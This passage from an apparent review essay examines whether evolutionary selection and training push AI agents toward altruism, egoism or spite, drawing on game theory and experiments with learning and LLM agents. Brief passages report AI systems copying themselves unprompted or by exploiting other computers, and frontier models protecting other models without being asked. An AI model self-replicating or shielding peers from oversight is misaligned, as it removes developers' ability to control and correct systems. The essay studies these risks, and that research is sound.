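One number can therefore change how a model treats others in several games, much as α does. But the direction that Zhang and colleagues found may be closer to a norm of fair division than to a weight on others. Strengthening it made the model demand more before accepting an offer in the Ultimatum Game. An agent with a positive α would instead accept lower offers, since refusing leaves both players with less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so the result does not show what pretraining alone provides.

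Pretraining presumably also lowers the complexity penalty on other general rules. A model that has read about splitting equally or returning favours could follow either rule without optimising any utility. A weight on others survives only if no rule with a lower penalty does as well across the games.

Later training may also penalize distance from the original model rather than complexity. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended towards those closest to the original model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which compares the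 probabilities that two models give to the same outputs.

Suppose a model shares a resource in 60 percent of cases, takes it all in 20 percent and fails the task in the other 20 percent. If training rewards sharing and taking equally and gives nothing for failure, the closest policy that never fails shares in 75 percent of cases and takes everything in 25 percent. Sharing remains three times as common as taking, whichever has the simpler description. When several strategies earn the same reward, the model's starting point may therefore matter more than ε_R or ε_P.

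This also affects the competition between altruists and agents with a fixed action. If all partners are alike, R(1/3) and B(0.75) produce the same outputs on the training tasks, so they are equally close to the original model and earn the same reward. A preference for staying close to that model therefore favours neither. Only a separate penalty, such as weight decay or a penalty on tokens, would favour the fixed action.

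### Do AI systems undergo natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will come to meet the usual conditions for evolution: they vary, later systems inherit features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expected competition to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025) replied that AI development is more like domestication, since people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. They accepted that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be dangerous.

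Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the question in a 2026 paper on what they call evolvable AI. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say its distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings is useful, but they want measurable thresholds for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution.

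The theory of preference evolution applies both to agents selected by a breeder and to agents in an ecosystem, because it requires only a score that determines which agents continue. But the setting affects who decides the score and the charges for complexity. A breeder can reward concern for others directly, or reduce the charge for the computing it requires. In an ecosystem, agents would have to obtain their own computing, and would presumably face the full charge for optimising.

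Müller and colleagues argue that human breeders of increasingly complex systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. A breeder who tests each agent only with partners of its own kind could not tell an altruist with a weight of 1/3 from an agent that always plays 0.75.

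## Scoring rules and experiments with learning agents

So far, an agent has spread if it earned a higher payoff than the residents. A developer may instead keep the agents that outperform their partners, and this can change which agents survive. At κ = 0.5, an altruist with a weight of 1/3 earns 0.4463 against an egoist, which earns 0.4649. If the developer keeps the higher scorer of each pair, this altruist loses to an egoist every time they meet.

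### Ranking agents against their partners

A ranking is less harsh on the altruist in a larger population. Suppose that N agents play a round robin, in which everyone meets everyone else once, and that only one of them is an altruist. It averages 0.4463. Each egoist meets the altruist once and other egoists N − 2 times, so it averages

0.4444 + 0.0204/(N − 1)

where 0.0204 is the extra payoff an egoist gets from meeting the altruist instead of another egoist. The altruist itself is only 0.0018 above 0.4444. It comes first if N − 1 is greater than the ratio of these two numbers, which is 11.1 before rounding. The altruist therefore tops the ranking in populations of 13 or more and comes last in smaller ones. A milder altruist with a weight of 0.1 does less for its partners and needs only 6 agents.

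Ranking also changes the stable weight. An agent's lead over the average of the others grows when any one opponent does worse, at a rate of λ = 1/(N − 1). Adding this to the derivation of the stable weight gives

α = (ρ − λ)/(1 − λρ)

where ρ is the slope of the partner's response, as before. At κ = 0.5 the results are:

| Agents in the round robin | Stable weight | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
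| 2 | −1 | 0.375 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 13 | 0.23 | 0.461 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.467 |
| Very many | 0.33 | 0.469 |

With two agents, the externality term κa_i a_j appears in both payoffs and cancels from the difference between them. Each agent therefore does best by playing 0.5 whatever the other does, and both earn less than egoists would.

By contrast, a spiteful newcomer with κ = −0.5 ranks first in a population of any size, because it earns 0.1607 against an egoist, while the egoist earns 0.1558.

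Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem for tournaments of submitted strategies in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Organisers usually reward the top places, so an entrant gains from pushing a rival down. If a player could secretly inflict a large loss on an opponent, it would do so even if it lost a little itself. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to harm a rival without losing much themselves, and larger in more complex games. He also points out that a large field does not always help, because if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is still effectively zero-sum.

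He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so no agent competes for a place with anyone it plays. In the example at κ = 0.5, the altruist earns 0.4463 from the egoists in the other group while its rivals earn 0.4444 from the same opponents, so it comes first regardless of the number of entrants. The split provides less information, since each strategy meets about half as many opponents. The incentive can also return if outsiders combine the two rankings and treat the highest scorer overall as the winner.

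### Four routes to spite in training

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, apply similar reasoning to AI training. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This is broader than a constant negative α, because it includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. They describe four ways in which training might produce it:

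1. A spiteful agent may get its way because others believe it will accept large losses in a conflict. This is the commitment argument again.
2. Harming others may directly raise an agent's score, as it does when a developer keeps only the top scorer.
3. An agent may learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it brings no benefit.
4. Training may produce a motive that was useful in some situations and that the agent then applies too widely.

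Their advice includes selecting agents on absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and filtering the human data they imitate. They also suggest removing games in which actions are strategic substitutes. The shared code library is such a game, and selection favoured a weight of −0.5 in it even though every contribution helped both agents. A developer who removed only the games in which agents harm one another would therefore leave it in. Selecting on absolute performance would not help there either, because the spiteful agent earns more in absolute terms.

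Macé and colleagues also propose replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that train the same abilities. In the simple model, zero-sum games are a problem because they do not select against spite. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, then u_j = −u_i, and an agent with weight α maximises (1 − α)u_i. Every agent with a weight below 1 therefore plays the same way, so a strongly spiteful agent scores as well as an egoist.

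Punishment raises a similar problem. If agents cooperate because each would punish a defector forever, they never carry out the punishment during training, so nothing selects against a punishment that is far too harsh. Macé and colleagues add that training might more easily produce a simple taste for punishing than a calculation of when punishment is worthwhile. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, a cost of complexity removes the unused punishment. Which happens would depend on whether training penalises storing the punishment at all or only favours the simplest motive that produces it.

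Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose goals they had otherwise failed to control. It is unclear how much the motives an agent forms early in training shape its final goals. Agents known to be less spiteful might also receive worse offers from competitors, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

### How long agents learn before they are scored

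The altruist's advantage depends on its partner's response, and a learning partner needs time to respond. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) measured how long this takes. Their main example is a repeated donation game, in which a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 2. A strategy sets the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

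After each repeated game, a learner considers a slightly altered version of its strategy and decides whether to adopt it. McAvoy and colleagues compared two rules for this decision. A selfish learner adopts any change that raises its own payoff. A "fairness-mediated team learner" mostly adopts changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and mostly adopts changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

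Under this second rule, the weight the learner places on its partner's payoff depends on how their payoffs compare. When the payoffs are level, the learner is fully altruistic (α = 1). When it is behind, it narrows the gap by maximising its own payoff minus its partner's, which makes it spiteful (α = −1).

McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of learners with random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Pairs of selfish learners mostly defected, and only about 6 percent ended in mutual cooperation. When just one of the two was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

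A simplified version of the game shows how one learner can change the other. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after its partner has defected. In a long game, a partner that always cooperates earns 2p − 1 per round, and one that always defects earns 2q. Cooperating is therefore better for a selfish partner if

p − q > 1/2

When play starts from mutual defection, payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries some cooperation. If its partner takes advantage, their payoffs diverge, and the team learner's concern for fairness keeps q low. Once the gap between p and q is wide enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating and learns to do so. The partner doesn't need to know what the team learner values, though in the model it does know exactly how well an altered strategy would do.

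Both aims are necessary. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner that valued only the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. In the simplified game, such a learner raises q along with p, which removes its partner's reason to cooperate. Learners that valued only fairness got equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as two selfish learners.

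McAvoy and colleagues then let selection act on the learning rules, using the average payoff of each rule against each other rule after a fixed number of learning steps. The result depended on that number:

- Below about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. Team learners did better with each other, but selfish learners did better against either kind.
- Between about 20 and 60 steps, the initially more common rule could hold its ground.
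- Above about 60 steps, team learning took over, even from a starting share of one in a thousand.

A developer who scores agents early may therefore select egoists from a population in which agents that care about others would have won if given more time. The exact thresholds are specific to this game and to the size of the changes that learners try. Selfish learning can also survive long horizons in games where two selfish learners reach an efficient outcome, even if they share it unequally. In the "hero game", for example, both players gain if they choose different actions, but each wants the better role. Selfish learners settle on one of the two arrangements and so reach the highest average payoff, which team learners cannot improve on.

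In this experiment, selection did act on what learners try to maximise. But McAvoy and colleagues did not penalise team learners for their greater complexity. A team learner has to track two payoffs and switch between two aims, so its advantage could disappear if the extra computation carried a penalty.

### Evolving the rewards themselves

Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, gave selection more freedom by letting it shape the rewards that a reinforcement learner experiences. Pairs of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating had a cost c and gave the partner a benefit b. Each agent inherited four numbers as its rewards, one for each outcome of a round. A positive number made the agent more likely to repeat its last action, and a negative number made it less likely. The agent's fitness was its average real payoff once learning had settled.

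They first compared four patterns of reward:

| Pattern | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Positive | Negative | Positive | Zero |
| Other-regarding | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Selfish | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Manipulator | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |

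Realistic rewards have the same signs as the real payoffs, so this pattern is the closest to ordinary egoism. Dridi and Akçay use "selfish" for an agent that learns to defect whatever its partner does. Realistic learners can invade a population of selfish learners because they also defect against them but sometimes learn to cooperate with one another.

Each of the other three types can invade a population of other-regarding learners. Other-regarding learners survive only alongside realistic ones, and only under particular conditions. Let q_RR be the probability that two realistic learners end up cooperating, and q_RO the probability that a realistic and an other-regarding learner do. The other-regarding type can enter a realistic population if q_RO is larger than q_RR and

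b/c > (1 − q_RR)/(q_RO − q_RR)

For example, if q_RR is 0.5 and q_RO is 0.8, the benefit must be at least 1.67 times the cost. The other-regarding agent gains if its persistent cooperation makes its partner more likely to learn to cooperate, and loses whenever the partner learns to exploit it.

When Dridi and Akçay let all four rewards evolve freely, six of the 16 possible patterns of positive and negative rewards were consistently common. Four of these six made mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, which supports conditional cooperation. The selfish pattern was also common, but the purely other-regarding one was not.

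This is weaker evidence against altruism than it sounds, because the other-regarding pattern is extreme. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent whose utility is its own payoff plus α times its partner's gets 2α − 1 from being exploited and 2 − α from exploiting a cooperator. The pattern requires the first to be positive and the second negative, so α must be greater than 2, which means the agent must care more than twice as much about its partner as about itself. An agent with α = 1/3 would have the same signs as a realistic learner. It might still cooperate more often than an egoist, because the size of the rewards affects which outcome a pair learns, but comparing the four patterns would not distinguish it from an egoist.

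Dridi and Akçay's agents could not see one another's rewards and influenced each other only through their behaviour over a long shared history. Together with McAvoy and colleagues' results, this suggests that selection can favour some regard for others even when agents cannot see each other's utilities, if partners stay together and learn. In both studies, the concern that succeeded depended on the partner's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks, which also responded to other agents' rewards, did well only when cooperators met cooperators or groups shared one network.

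### Selecting strategies written by language models

Language models make such experiments easier to run but harder to interpret, because a model's behavior partly reflects its training. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, kept the richer half of each generation of 12 agents, all built on the same model. In each of 12 rounds, a donor could give up any part of its resources, and the recipient received double that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but a donor could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, how that partner had behaved before, and so on for up to three steps.

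The results differed between models and between runs of the same model. Cooperation took hold in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation in those runs gave away between 50 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two runs where cooperation did not take hold. A small difference at the start may therefore have decided the outcome. When donors could also give up resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's, Claude agents rarely did so and became richer. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer.

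Keeping the richer half of a small population scores agents relative to one another. A donor that gives up one unit also raises the average of the 11 others by 2/11, so its lead over that average falls by about 1.18. The scoring rule therefore worked slightly against generosity, which makes Claude's success more striking if selection was responsible for it.

Selection may not have caused the rise in generosity. Vallinder and Hughes noted that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. If the survivors in each generation give one percentage point less than average, selection favours meanness. But if newcomers give four points more than the survivors, the average of six survivors and six newcomers still rises by one point per generation. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows more generally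 that a strong enough bias towards cooperation in new strategies can keep players cooperating most of the time even when the payoffs favour defection.

How new strategies arise affects the outcome even without language models. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), many games remained unresolved when new strategies were drawn evenly from all possible probabilities, and a moderate bias towards extreme probabilities worked much better. For language models, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) notes that emergent norms also depend on the model's built-in tendencies and the prompt's wording. A control without selection, like the one *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* later included, can separate these influences from the effects of selection.

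Even with such a control, Vallinder and Hughes's experiment would not have tested selection on utilities. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own resources, and only the written strategies for pursuing that goal were inherited.

### Selecting prompted dispositions

Other experiments come closer to selecting utilities, because agents inherit an instruction about how to treat others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and turned 25 strategies of each type into programs. Each agent inherited one of these attitudes and drew a new program with that attitude for every match. In each step, one agent was copied with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random, until all the agents had the same attitude.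 No model rewrote anything between generations, so the process didn't have the kind of bias found in the earlier experiment.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated this with four newer models, using populations of 12 and 500 runs for each condition. With equal starting numbers and no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, the neutral attitude came first. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt show how much the conditions matter:

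| Starting population | Moves reversed by error | Aggressive wins | Cooperative wins | Neutral wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 60% | 23% | 17% |

Without selection, an attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share, which is 67 percent for the aggressive attitude in the last two rows. It won less often than that in both rows, so selection worked against aggression even there, though only slightly in the last row. Under the same conditions, with the game disguised as a real-world scenario, aggressive agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash won 77 percent of the time.

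Without errors, aggression did badly because cooperative agents earned more against both aggressive and cooperative partners. Each Claude agent earned 1.00 per round when both were aggressive, 2.98 when both were cooperative, and about 1.89 when one was aggressive and the other cooperative. This cooperation was conditional, as Willis and colleagues observed in the original experiment that cooperative and neutral strategies usually began by cooperating and then broadly copied the opponent's last move. Errors hurt such strategies because one mistaken defection can provoke another.

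The advantage also depended on how good a model was at being aggressive. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies first, aggressive agents earned 2.82 per round against cooperative ones. Their share of wins when both types started in equal numbers rose from 2 to 23 percent.

Cooperative agents, which were instructed to cooperate, and neutral agents, which were not, each won 49 percent of the time under the first set of conditions because they behaved almost identically. Selection could therefore hardly favor one over the other. The experiment selected among dispositions assigned by prompts, and it gives little reason to think that a cooperative disposition is better than a neutral one that reciprocates.

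Larger groups are much less favourable. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 512 simulated users chose between three models and between a "Collective" and a "Selfish" instruction, and copied peers who did better. Their agents met in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, contributions doubled and everyone shared the proceeds. In the collective risk game, everyone benefited if at least half contributed. In the resource game, taking too much reduced later harvests. The averages at the end of 2,000 generations were:

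| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Willis and colleagues also suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents, which then do very well. If half the population is Collective, this happens in about 6 percent of random groups of 4 and practically never in groups of 64. Random grouping therefore provides some of the benefit of assortment, but only when groups are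 small.

Random changes to the instruction were equally likely in either direction, so this result does not come from a bias in how models rewrite strategies. As in the previous experiment, selection acted on assigned dispositions. The behavior that a disposition produced also varied by model. In a four-player version of the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated in 39 percent of cases and GPT's in 67 percent.

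### A simulated society with inherited morals

Two studies from September 2025 placed language models in richer settings. *Why Are We Moral?* simulated hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused ones about their family, reciprocal ones about those who shared their concern for others, and universal ones about everybody. Children inherited their parents' type without any change. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80:

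| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row seems to contradict the theory, in which hiding utilities favours egoists. Zhou and colleagues explain that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook potential partners for selfish ones and refused to cooperate, whereas universal agents could not make this mistake. Agents also met repeatedly and remembered what others had done, so the selfish ones' aggression soon revealed their type. The theory's result applies to strangers who learn nothing about each other.

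The selfish type also had a handicap that an egoist in the externality game does not. By definition, it did not care for its children after birth, but newborns started with so little health that they typically needed food from a parent, so its failure was partly built into the design. Most settings had four runs, so the differences between the other types could easily be due to chance. The study selected among moral types that the researchers had assigned and did not let new ones arise.

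### Observing habits without selection

The other study, *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), involved no selection. It placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. Residents were happiest in a half-full block, and preferred a block slightly over half full to one equally far under. This creates a conflict between individual and common interests. For example, if an agent moves from a block with 20 residents to one with 30, its own utility rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but the total utility of the two blocks falls from 43.0 to 41.7.

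Li and colleagues asked agents to consider both their own utility and the total utility, and let them decide how to weigh the two. The researchers then classified each action by its effects. Without a public message board, 54.5 percent of o3-mini's actions were classified as egoistic and none as altruistic. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8 percent were altruistic and none egoistic. The altruistic category includes actions that helped the group without reducing the agent's own utility, so an altruistic action was not necessarily a sacrifice. The percentages may also be based on few actions. Gemini's, for example, match what 13 actions would produce.

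The message board made some models more altruistic. Qwen2.5-7B's share of altruistic actions rose from zero to 22.7 percent, while o3-mini's stayed at zero. The experiment did not copy or remove agents based on their results, so these differences reflect the models' training and their response to the prompt. Later selection could act on these differences, but the experiment does not show which habits would survive.

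*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes act to protect other models without being asked to. It did not test whether selection caused this behaviour, so the same caution applies.
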